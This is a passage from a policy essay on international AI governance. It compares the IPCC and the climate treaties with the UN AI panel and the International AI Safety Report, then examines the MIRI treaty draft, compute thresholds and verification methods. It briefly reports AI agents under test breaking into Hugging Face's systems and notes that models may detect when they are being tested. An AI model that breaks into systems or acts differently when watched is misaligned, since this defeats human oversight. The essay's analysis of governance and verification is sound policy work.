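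At a virtual session on 4 December, the IPCC agreed a budget for 2027 and put off the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March. Skea had warned in April that all three reports could be ready by the end of 2028 only if governments decided before the end of 2026, so by his reckoning that is no longer possible. He called the December outcome encouraging. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the physical science group, called the IPCC's press release about it "misleading", because the work would go on only "under very difficult conditions".

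The governments in this dispute are using the consensus rule, which gives the panel's findings their authority, to contest the schedule and budget rather than any scientific finding. An AI panel with the same rule would give any state that expected to dislike its next report the same power over its schedule and budget.

### What the climate treaties achieved

The IPCC makes no rules, so states had to negotiate those separately, beginning with the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) of 1992. A framework convention sets a goal and a forum and leaves the hard obligations to later agreements. This makes it easy to join, and nearly every country joined the UNFCCC. Its goal was to stabilise greenhouse gases at a level that avoids dangerous interference with the climate, but it set no binding limits on any country's emissions. Global emissions are now roughly 50% higher than in 1990.

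The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 added binding targets for industrialised countries, which promised to cut their emissions to an average of about 5 per cent below 1990 levels over 2008–2012. The United States never ratified it and Canada withdrew. All 36 countries that took part to the end met their targets, although nine had to buy credits for reductions elsewhere. Much of the total fall in emissions came from the collapse of Soviet-bloc industry in the early 1990s, before the protocol existed. China and India had no targets, and the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by about half between 1990 and 2012, so the treaty failed in its purpose despite full compliance.

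The Paris Agreement of 2015 applies pledge and review to every party, rich or poor, and each is supposed to set itself a stronger target every five years. There is no penalty for missing it. The latest results are in the UN Environment Programme's Emissions Gap Report, which the South African newspaper Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) summarises:

| Measure | What the UN programme estimates |
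|---|---|
| Global emissions in 2025 | 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, 0.1 billion below 2024 |
| Cut needed by 2035 for the smallest overshoot of 1.5°C | 45 per cent below 2025 |
| Cut by 2035 if states carry out their pledges in full | 11–15 per cent |
| Warming by 2100 under current policies | 2.8°C |
| Warming by 2100 if states carry out their pledges and keep up similar efforts | 2.6°C |
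| Warming if states also meet their net-zero targets | about 2.1°C |

The pledges for 2035 thus come to between a quarter and a third of the cut that the lowest path requires. Most forecasts from around 2015 put warming by 2100 at between 3 and 4°C, so the outlook has improved, but nobody can say with much precision how much of the improvement is due to the Paris Agreement and how much to cheap solar panels.

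The review half of pledge and review also has an odd weakness, which is that a country can close the gap between what it promises and what its policies would deliver by withdrawing the promise. The total gap seems to have narrowed since the previous report, mainly because the United States left the agreement and the analysts replaced its pledge with its current policies in the sum.

Parties meet every year at a Conference of the Parties, or COP, and decide by consensus because they have never agreed on voting rules. COP31, held in Antalya in November 2026, ended without an overarching agreement after almost 50 hours of overtime. The European Union, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others rejected the final draft, which mentioned carbon capture but did not explicitly mention fossil fuels, according to the Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions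 deepen* (2026). They withheld consensus because they wanted a stronger text. The parties did adopt decisions on separate agenda items, and their earlier obligations still stand. The last comparable breakdown was in Copenhagen in 2009, according to 1news.az's *COP31 climate talks in Antalya collapse without agreement*.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 has worked better than the climate treaties. It controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, above all the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Like Kyoto and Paris, it followed a framework convention, in its case signed two years earlier, but it has three features they lack. Parties may not trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside the protocol, so countries that stay out lose suppliers and customers. A fund, to which richer countries have given more than $4 billion, covers the extra costs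 that developing countries face in switching to substitutes. And the parties can vote by qualified majority to speed up the phase-out of a chemical already on the list, without every parliament having to ratify the change.

Every UN member state has joined the Montreal Protocol. The parties have phased out almost 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances it controls, and scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

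The ozone treaty's clever drafting explains only part of that. A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs and could soon sell something else, whereas fossil fuels supply most of the world's energy. Scientists can also detect CFC emissions by sampling the air, without any declaration from companies or governments. In 2018, they found this way that emissions of one banned CFC had risen, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China, where the authorities cracked down.

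Scientific panels advised the parties in both cases, and the parties mostly believed them. The cases differed in how expensive it was to act and how much a country lost by staying out. Even a very good IPCC for AI should therefore not be expected to produce a treaty by itself, and a later failure to agree on one would be little evidence of the quality of its reports.

### The two panels that exist for AI

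The older of the two AI bodies writes the *International AI Safety Report*. Governments at the UK's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park agreed to support the report in November 2023, and Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The body published an interim version in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025. The other body is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. In 2024, a UN advisory group called for an expert panel modelled on the IPCC, according to The Star's *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn* (2024), and the General Assembly established one by consensus in August 2025.

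| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN Scientific Panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Assess research on climate change without prescribing policy | Summarise the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, its risks and ways to manage them | Assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts without prescribing policy |
| Appointment | Governments and observers nominate authors, and the Bureau selects them | A chair leads independent writers, with advice from nominees of 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN | The Secretary-General recommends 40 people after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them for three years |
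| Government approval | Yes, line by line for the summary | No | No |
| Frequency | Every five to seven years, with occasional special reports | Full reports in January 2025 and February 2026, with short updates in between | Every year, with thematic briefs when the panel sees a need |
| Scope | Climate science, impacts and responses | General-purpose AI, chiefly its risks | All non-military AI, including its benefits |

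Neither AI body has copied the IPCC's most distinctive feature, government approval of its reports. Governments' nominees advise the chair of the *International AI Safety Report*, according to the UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety expert advisory panel*, but the writers decide on the text. The UN panel differs even more from the IPCC. Its members serve in a personal capacity, and its findings "are not subject to UN review or approval", according to the UN's *FAQ*.

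The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) allows no more than two of the 40 members to share a nationality or an affiliation, excludes UN employees, and requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. More than 2,600 people applied. The members, whose term began on 12 February 2026, elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. Bengio now leads both of the world's main AI assessments, which should keep them from contradicting each other by accident, but anyone who distrusts his judgement has reason to distrust both.

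The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and released a preliminary report on 1 July. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to a UN (2026) press release. According to Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded, the co-chairs left policy recommendations out of the preliminary report to guard against politicisation.

The protection has not worked on everyone. When the General Assembly appointed the members, an American delegate complained of "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen them. The Inquirer reported her saying that the United States would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" open to authoritarian influence. The panel has no such authority, since it can neither make nor enforce rules. But the objection matters because about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's top AI clusters is in the United States. Because the findings don't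 require line-by-line approval, the American government has not endorsed any of them and can easily dismiss them.

Giving the United States a vote on the summary might not have helped. A government that disliked the panel this much could have used the vote to delay the report instead of disowning it. The UN seems to have preferred a report that some governments ignore to one that governments could delay. That looks like the better choice for a subject that moves quickly, though it gives up the authority that led people to ask for an IPCC for AI.

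Governments still have some hold over the UN panel. The resolution gives it a secretariat "within existing resources" and relies on voluntary donations for much of the rest. According to Fudan University's commentary *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), the preliminary report lists Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network, a private foundation, as donors. The General Assembly can also decide during a review due in 2027 whether to continue the panel's terms of reference. States cannot edit the panel's findings, but they can underfund or close it, and the IPCC's year shows that underfunding is a real danger.

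A panel that is independent of governments can still have ties to industry. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it was assessing. The resolution requires members to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts, at nomination and afterwards, but does not require the UN to publish the disclosures. Publishing them would be an easy remedy. The IPCC also has a conflict-of-interest policy, but thousands of outside reviewers and 195 governments scrutinize its drafts as well.

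### Whether AI suits an assessment panel

The case for a panel starts with governments that have no experts of their own. According to *AI explained*, from the UN's regional information centre (UNRIC), many developing countries depend on AI systems that they cannot build, inspect or audit. By the UN's count, 118 countries have taken no part in any of the influential international processes on AI governance. Without a panel, a health minister in one of them has to rely on companies' claims about their products, or on a foreign government that may want the products sold. She has this problem whether she worries about a biased diagnostic tool or about AI that escapes human control, so the case for a panel does not depend on which harms come first.

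Critics of the climate model object that AI changes faster than an assessment cycle. This objection is nearly decisive against a body on the IPCC's schedule. If some measured ability of AI systems doubled every six months, it would double 14 times over a seven-year cycle, and a government still relying on the last report at the end of that cycle would underestimate the ability by a factor of about 16,000. With annual reports, the error would never exceed a factor of four, and ten weeks after publication it would be a factor of about 1.3.

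In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN panel published its first thematic brief, an assessment of that breach, on 21 September, roughly ten weeks later. By comparison, at least 32 months will pass between the selection of authors for the IPCC's seventh assessment and its first report. According to the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel concluded that the conditions for losing control of an AI system had come together outside a laboratory, and that stopping this incident did not provide assurance about more capable systems. It also noted that the obvious lesson was that basic cybersecurity had been neglected.

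Annual reports and briefs therefore answer most of the objection about speed, but they leave the panel less time for checking. It released the brief as an "advance unedited version", and it had only a few months for the preliminary report, which is too short to handle 78,000 review comments. It would be sensible to treat the briefs as early warnings and correct them in the annual report, but how well that works won't be clear until the panel first has to withdraw a claim.

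Writing reports faster also doesn't fill gaps in the research. The panel itself describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers need evidence before they act, but acting may be too late by the time the evidence is clear. The panel synthesises existing studies, and it found those on AI's effects on the wider economy and the environment too uneven to support firm conclusions. Next year's edition will improve on that only if other people do the research.

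A different worry is that there is too little agreement among AI experts for a panel to report. The IPCC can attach calibrated words to its findings, with "likely" meaning a probability of at least 66 per cent and "very likely" at least 90. It is hard to see how anyone could do that at present for the claim that AI will escape human control. Members of the UN panel do not even talk about the danger in the same way. At the July launch, Ressa said that the risks, including those "to our species", were too high. In September another member, the Google DeepMind executive Joelle Barral, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. (Ressa, at the same event, also asked for more nuance, so the distance between them may be smaller than the quotations suggest.)

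But the IPCC did not start from consensus either. In its first report, in 1990, it wrote that the warming observed so far could still be natural variability, and that it did not expect to detect the human effect unequivocally for a decade or more. Governments signed the framework convention two years later. The comparison makes AI research look slightly more settled than it is, because climate scientists in 1990 already agreed on the physics of greenhouse gases and disagreed mainly about how much warming would come and when. AI researchers have no comparable theory for calculating how a more capable system would behave.

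Still, a panel can be useful without consensus if it reports disagreement accurately. The UN panel is instructed to record where scientists agree and disagree, and the writers of the *International AI Safety Report* are asked, under its procedures, to acknowledge where and why experts disagree. In September, Bengio distinguished what scientists know about AI risks from what one can "plausibly" extrapolate from that knowledge, on which they still differ. The lack of government approval helps with accurate reporting, since no delegation can insist on hiding or inventing a dispute. Frequent reports help less, because they let readers see whether the experts are converging but don't give the experts a reason to converge.

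Neither annual reports nor briefs address the objection about closed data. Carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere, so any country with a suitable site and instrument can measure it. But a few companies hold the most important facts about frontier AI, such as how a model behaved in testing before its release. The UN panel lists this gap between what companies and the public know as one obstacle to measuring AI. It adds that models may have memorised public test questions or may detect when someone is testing them, so even outsiders with access can get misleading results.

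The General Assembly gave the panel no right to demand anything from a company. Some members have industry experience, including Barral and Jian Wang, the founder of Alibaba Cloud, but they serve as individuals and cannot be expected to share their employers' confidential results. The panel could assess the Hugging Face breach because the breach had become public. Publishing more often would not enable it to assess incidents that companies keep secret. The Fudan commentary recommends independent testing and a common channel for reporting incidents. Companies might agree to both, but if they refuse, only a government or a treaty body with powers of inspection could compel them.

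## Designs for an AI agency or treaty, and whether compliance could be checked

Several research groups have drafted treaties that would create a body with the power to inspect AI companies. These drafts can show whether a set of rules is consistent and whether inspectors could detect violations. No government has negotiated over any of them, so they provide no evidence about which states would join.

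### The MIRI agreement, clause by clause

The fullest draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to build it safely. In Article I, the parties promise not to build superintelligence and to prevent anyone in their territory from building it. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that ability, so the article presumes that anyone who exceeds the agreement's limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors then only have to show that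 someone exceeded a limit.

Article IV puts those limits on training compute. Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer must submit its code and data for review, use only approved techniques, and get written permission from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Training below 10²² needs no permission. Further training of existing models has a separate limit of 10²³, because people have downloaded the weights of many of them and no treaty can recall the copies. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it.

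The main limit, 10²⁴ FLOP, is strict. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and between 50 and 100 models had passed the limit by mid-2025. The agreement would therefore ban training runs of a size that many companies had already completed, although the coalition could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

Article V requires any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia, to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would be affected. Each state has 120 days to find its clusters and register their location, type, quantity and serial numbers, and must update the register every 90 days. It must give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and a broken chip counts as a working one until the coalition certifies its destruction. Owners keep their chips and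 can still use them remotely. The 120-day deadline doesn't quite fit the timetable in the appendix, where the search for clusters of 16 to 100 chips continues into the second year.

Under Article VI, inspectors follow new chips from the factory to a declared facility, and production stops wherever they can't do this. Article VII gives them continuous access to the facilities. If inspectors cannot tell what the chips are doing, the operator must switch the chips off.

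Article VIII restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as research on better AI chips and on training with scattered chips. The coalition's staff decide which of this work states must monitor and which they must ban. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, remains unrestricted. Article IX provides for interviews with researchers, records of where they work, and auditors inside some organisations. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at around 5,000, few enough that tracking the most important people is conceivable. They admit that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might still escape notice if they pursued a quite different approach to AI.

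A Coalition Technical Body, led by a director-general, coordinates the inspections and can change a threshold on its own authority for 30 days if waiting would be dangerous. An Executive Council is above it, which at first has only two members, the United States and China, and acts by consensus.

An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had a much larger council. It had 15 members, the Security Council's five permanent members and ten elected ones, and there was also a conference in which every party could vote. A majority of the council could order a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, so no country could block an inspection of itself. The later text requires consensus for such inspections, so either Washington or Beijing can block one.

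Scher and colleagues defend the small council on the grounds that it reflects where power over AI lies and can act faster. Both countries would also run their own intelligence operations and see everything the technical body collects. But the change restores the veto that protected Syria in the Security Council and gives it to the two countries with the most to inspect. Other countries would have little say, and the two council members could amend the agreement by consensus after the others had signed it.

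Smaller countries would join mainly to get chips, because there is a presumption of approval for sales to members and of denial for sales to outsiders. To leave, a state must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, surrender or disable its chip clusters and chip-making equipment. Article XII still applies to it after it leaves. Under that article, a party with credible evidence of a superintelligence project may sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware, normally after trying sanctions and diplomacy, and the other parties agree not to retaliate.

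The Executive Council is supposed to review each such attack, but it decides by consensus, so it could not condemn an American or Chinese attack without the attacker's vote. The articles on training and chips fit together well, but the enforcement articles work only as long as the two leading members trust each other, and the draft is written on the assumption that they don't. When the paper appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026, Scher and colleagues still wrote in the abstract that the political will for such an agreement did not exist.

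### How long a forbidden training run takes

The limit on training and the limit on unregistered chips depend on each other, because a patient cheat can make up for a small cluster by running it for longer. The time needed is:

days = threshold ÷ (chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 86,400)

Sixteen chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, about that of an H100, do roughly 5.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP a day at 40 per cent utilisation (the share of peak speed reached in practice). They take 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about five years to reach 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues get 7.3 days and two years because they assume 50 per cent utilisation and a less precise number format that the chip processes twice as fast. A cheat would use that format too, so two years is the safer figure for planning.

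Larger hidden clusters are much faster, and a treaty's success depends on whether anyone would find them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how the signs of a data centre fade as it gets smaller. The table lists its findings alongside the times the formula gives at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and 40 per cent utilisation.

| Hidden H100-class chips | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | How it looks from outside |
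|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 days | 9½ months | Fits in a 12-metre container, with ordinary air conditioning |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or supermarket |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | Cooling towers far too large for the building, and a 10-megawatt power draw |

A cluster of 1,000 chips could finish a forbidden training run in a month, and satellites would probably not detect it. Just under 10,000 chips running for a year would do about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so governments could enforce a limit somewhere above that figure with satellites alone, but not one a hundred times lower. Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four set a hard limit on training. Two set it at 10²⁷ FLOP, one at 10²⁵, and MIRI's at 10²⁴. To enforce the lower limits, governments would have to find mid-sized clusters through sales records, police work and informers.

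Better algorithms make the problem worse every year. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. The estimate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024), which studied models published up to 2023 and found that the compute needed halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At a threefold gain a year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in five years' time would achieve what takes 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today. Matching what a 10²⁴ FLOP run achieves today would take only 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, which 16 chips could do in about a week without permission. Across the plausible range, it would take between just under three and almost eight years for the compute needed to match today's forbidden run to fall below the reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP.

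The five-year figure for 16 chips is therefore misleading even now. A cheat would do best to wait about 18 months for better algorithms and then train for 11 months, reaching the same capability in about half the time.

A treaty can respond by lowering the threshold every year, but inspectors then have to find smaller and smaller clusters, going from ones that satellites can see to ones that fit in a container. MIRI therefore puts a ban on research at the centre of its plan, although it dislikes such bans (Scher and colleagues call them "normally a bad idea"). The ban would also have to stop sudden advances such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which alone cut the compute needed by an estimated factor of 7.2.

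### Designs that restrict less

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would inspect governments instead of companies. It would set minimum standards and certify each jurisdiction whose laws and regulators met them. Members would refuse imports of goods made with AI in uncertified jurisdictions, and could stop selling chips to those jurisdictions. Aviation already works somewhat like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well states oversee their airlines, and the American regulator bars airlines from opening new routes to the United States if their home country's oversight falls short.

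Under this scheme, foreign inspectors would not need to see anyone's model weights, which removes one of the main reasons to refuse inspection. The standards could also cover discrimination or fraud, whereas a compute threshold has no effect on a biased hiring tool trained with a thousandth of the limit. The main weakness is enforcement, because a certified government might be lenient with its own leading company, and refusing American or Chinese goods would hurt most countries more than it would hurt the United States or China. As AI spreads, nearly all goods will be made with it, so refusing a country's AI-made goods would mean refusing nearly everything it exports.

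A "CERN for AI" is a joint laboratory, but people use the name for very different plans. Ho and colleagues' AI Safety Project would let everyone else carry on as before. The laboratory that Wasil considers would have a monopoly on superintelligence, so it would need nearly all the provisions of the MIRI agreement. Scher and colleagues reject a joint project for now, arguing that an international team wouldn't know how to make superintelligence safe either. However, they list a globally monitored project among the possible conditions for lifting the ban they propose.

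CERN is a better precedent for the safety laboratory than for a laboratory with a monopoly on the world's most capable AI. Its founding convention of 1953 rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. A monopoly laboratory could hardly publish its methods, and its members' armed forces would take a close interest in it.

The newest proposal is much more modest. In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Chesterman and Hall (2026), who were both involved in the UN advisory body on AI, call for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency. It would maintain a shared evidence base, support common standards for testing models and reporting incidents, help governments build up their regulators, and give states a trusted place to exchange information about frontier risks. It would not license every model. They want a coalition of willing states to begin without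 waiting for a universal treaty, and name Britain, France, India, Japan and Singapore among the possible founders. They write that the United States and China would be indispensable in the long run but should not be able to delay the start.

This design looks the easiest of these to set up, because most of the work needs no new powers and a network of national AI institutes already does some of it. It also covers both present harms and the catastrophes some people fear. But an agency without the United States or China would have no authority over most frontier developers. A common standard for incident reports helps only if companies file them, and the founders could compel only companies under their own jurisdiction. Chesterman and Hall see the problem as more public-private than East-West, which if anything strengthens the case for including the companies' home governments.

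### How inspectors would check

An inspectorate has to track new chips, check what declared chips are doing, and find undeclared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think the first two jobs would stay feasible as thresholds fell, but they are pessimistic about the third. Their pessimism is more telling because they work for the Existential Risk Observatory, which wants such treaties.

New chips are the easiest to track because their production depends on a few firms, including TSMC, ASML and the only three that make the fast memory AI chips need. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and again when a declared data centre installs it.

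Response times can show roughly where a chip is after it has been sold. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 1,500 km away. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends that the United States use this method to catch smugglers, along with video inspections and surprise requests to send a chip back. The paper also argues that export controls would be a good place to test these methods before a treaty depended on them. That seems right, since the United States has its own reasons to pay for the trial.

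The basic way to check declared chips is for the operator to report its workloads and for inspectors to rerun a sample to see whether they get the same result. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe devices that could make false declarations harder, such as taps that record the data passing between chips and meters that measure their power use. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead proposes monitoring the link between a whole cluster and the outside world. A cruder method is to connect the chips with slower cables. With the algorithms of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so a data centre with slow cables can serve customers but not train models.

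Scher and colleagues consider it much easier to check that nobody is training a new model than to check that an existing one isn't doing dangerous work, such as research on its own successors. In August 2025 they thought existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much. That judgement is now more than a year old, and the draft offers no tested method for checking existing models if the judgement is wrong.

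Undeclared chips are the main difficulty in checking compliance. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but the data centres it has located hold only 15 per cent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for, enough for a hundred secret clusters of 10,000. In one study, a program for spotting data centres in public satellite images found every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the program was tested on facilities that nobody was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten say even 100,000 chips might escape notice if they were deliberately concealed, though hiding that many would be difficult.

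The other source of evidence is people, since a secret data centre needs builders, electricians and researchers, and any of them might talk. Baker and colleagues describe whistleblower programmes as ready to use, but cannot say how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about the secret work and how loyal they are. The MIRI draft would offer asylum to informers and their families.

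The methods vary greatly in how ready they are. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware-based methods on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative", and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) covers checks on research. The table combines the judgements in these two papers with those in the other studies.

| Method | Readiness | Main limit |
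|---|---|---|
| Staff reports and interviews | Little preparation needed (Baker and colleagues) | Loyal or frightened staff may say nothing |
| Cloud companies' billing records | Deployable now (Ansari) | Omit chips that a company runs for itself |
| Satellite images | In use | Unreliable below about 10,000 chips |
| Software that recognises training runs | 95 per cent accurate with cooperative users (Ansari) | Nobody has tested it systematically against users who disguise their work |
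| Location by response time | Feasible with existing technology, but not yet used to check exports | Shows where a chip is, not what it does |
| Network taps and power sensors | Need substantial research (Baker and colleagues) | Cheats could probably get round early versions |
| Meters built into chips | No working prototype (Ansari) | Older chips don't have them |
| Checks on training data | Need further research (*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*) | Depend on proving which data went into a model |

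Ansari's main finding is that the methods a treaty needs most are the least mature. He cites an estimate that meters for chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and four more years to reach enough chips. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year over those five and a half to eight years, a fixed compute threshold would loosen by a factor of 400 to 6,500. A treaty signed soon would have to rely on human inspectors and informers, or on switching chips off, for most of its first decade.

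Ansari argues that hardware need not be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves traces, which is the standard IAEA seals meet. That is enough to deter a state that fears exposure, but not one that has already decided to leave the treaty.

### Objections and replies

Many people worry first that an agency that registers chips and keeps track of researchers will be abused. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement creates openings for authoritarian governments. They reply that without it a private company will probably build superintelligence, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. This reply is persuasive only to people who expect superintelligence fairly soon. Anyone else would be accepting certain surveillance to prevent a speculative danger. Baker and colleagues suggest safeguards that make sense on either view, such as leaving small-scale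 computing alone and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement through devices that can shut chips down.

A halt would also mean losing whatever better AI might have done for medicine or science. The MIRI draft would keep existing models in use and exempt many specialised ones, so the world would be giving up future general-purpose systems. Scher and colleagues think even a 10 per cent chance of extinction justifies doing so for decades. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more, so most put it lower. The case for some kind of halt is strong if the chance is 10 per cent, but at 0.1 per cent it would depend much more on how long the halt lasted and how much illness better AI could have prevented in that time.

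States that refuse to join are a problem for every design. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and if both countries stopped, someone else would catch up in a couple of years. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) proposes responding to holdouts with export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence. He runs ControlAI, which campaigns for such a ban, and he relies on the same bottlenecks in the chip supply. Those measures could work for years against a state that has to import its chips, but they would do much less against China, which makes some of its own, and nothing against the United States if it stayed out. Miotti himself expects that within a few years building superintelligence could take so few resources that nobody could monitor it. Bombing a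 holdout's data centres, which the MIRI draft allows as a last resort, might also leave inspectors unable to see what survived, as happened in Iran.

Armies and intelligence agencies will not want foreigners in their data centres. Trager and colleagues avoid this difficulty by leaving out military AI, which gives a large exemption to the states most likely to build dangerous systems. The MIRI draft includes military sites but allows more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors there. That compromise is sensible only if the automated methods work, and they still need years of research. Until they are ready, a government would have to let rival inspectors into its most secret buildings, switch off the chips there, or ask the other side to take its word.

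## What governments have agreed since 2023

Governments have signed many texts on AI since 2023, but none gives an international body the right to inspect an AI developer. Governments' conduct is still the best evidence of which proposals are politically possible. Signatures are weak evidence because most of these texts require nothing of the governments that sign them. It is much stronger evidence when a government spends money, opens its companies to outsiders or accepts a limit on its own behaviour. Refusals are also informative, but mainly about the leaders who refuse, and their successors may decide differently.

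Both the United States and China signed the declaration of the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, more companies presented safety frameworks. France hosted the next full summit in February 2025 and, according to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, shifted the focus towards innovation and investment. Sixty-one countries and regional blocs signed its declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain did not. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, the British government found the text too vague on global governance and too weak on national security, while the US government reportedly thought it too multilateral. A stronger text might have gained British support, but it would have added to the American objections.

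The first binding treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, opened for signature in September 2024. Its parties agree to respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI, and to report on how they do so. The Biden administration signed it on the first day. The convention has no inspectors, sets no limits on frontier models and lets states exempt national security. It shows that governments can agree on binding rules for AI, but its rules are not the kind the nuclear model requires.

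### The American position

At the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, again suggested that the world might need something like the IAEA for AI, but the American delegation rejected global governance of AI.

The United States offers an alternative through Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that want secure supplies of the chips, minerals and energy behind AI. In June 2026, 35 countries signed its declaration on AI opportunity, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). Jacob Helberg, the American under-secretary of state for economic affairs, said that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". The group also plans to speed up shipments of AI goods through Panama, with advance approval and cargo checks. Treaty designers want to track chips through the same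 supply chain, and some of the same procedures could serve that purpose too.

Washington is willing to control AI itself but objects to sharing that control. Earlier in 2026 it had Anthropic restrict foreigners' access to some of the company's most advanced models, according to Newswav's *Macron calls for global AI rules, warns of risks to democracies*. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, responded to Washington's objection by announcing that several democracies would start building a platform for common AI standards.

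### Geneva, and China's proposed organisation

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The General Assembly had created this forum in August 2025, together with the UN's scientific panel. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that more than 3,000 people attended, with delegations from 163 countries. António Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in a debate on AI, Berliner Zeitung reported.

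The results were voluntary and mostly concerned present harms or access to the technology. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) lists a child-safety pledge, a network and a fund to help countries build AI expertise, and an initiative on environmental transparency. The day after Guterres called for the pledge, a group of states launched a coalition on children's rights that would take it up (French Foreign Ministry, *Launch of the Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection*).

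Tony Oweke, who helped secure the creation of the panel and the dialogue as an adviser to Kenya's UN mission, doubts that the UN's role will change much soon. Member states cannot review either body until 2027 or 2028, when they might let both begin work on norms. Oweke also told Stokel-Walker that technology companies had called for governments to cooperate but "failed to show up in any meaningful ways" for the UN's discussions. In Stokel-Walker's article, Nighat Dad, a Pakistani lawyer who has advised the UN on AI, described the main limit on the UN's role: only a few AI companies and their home governments can slow AI development.

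China supports a larger UN role, but it also wants a new organisation. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and his government suggested Shanghai for its headquarters. As China presented it then, the organisation would coordinate policy and help poorer countries obtain AI, but it would have no inspectors. Its appeal is similar to Pax Silica's, since both promise members access to technology.

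### The Norwegian-Finnish call

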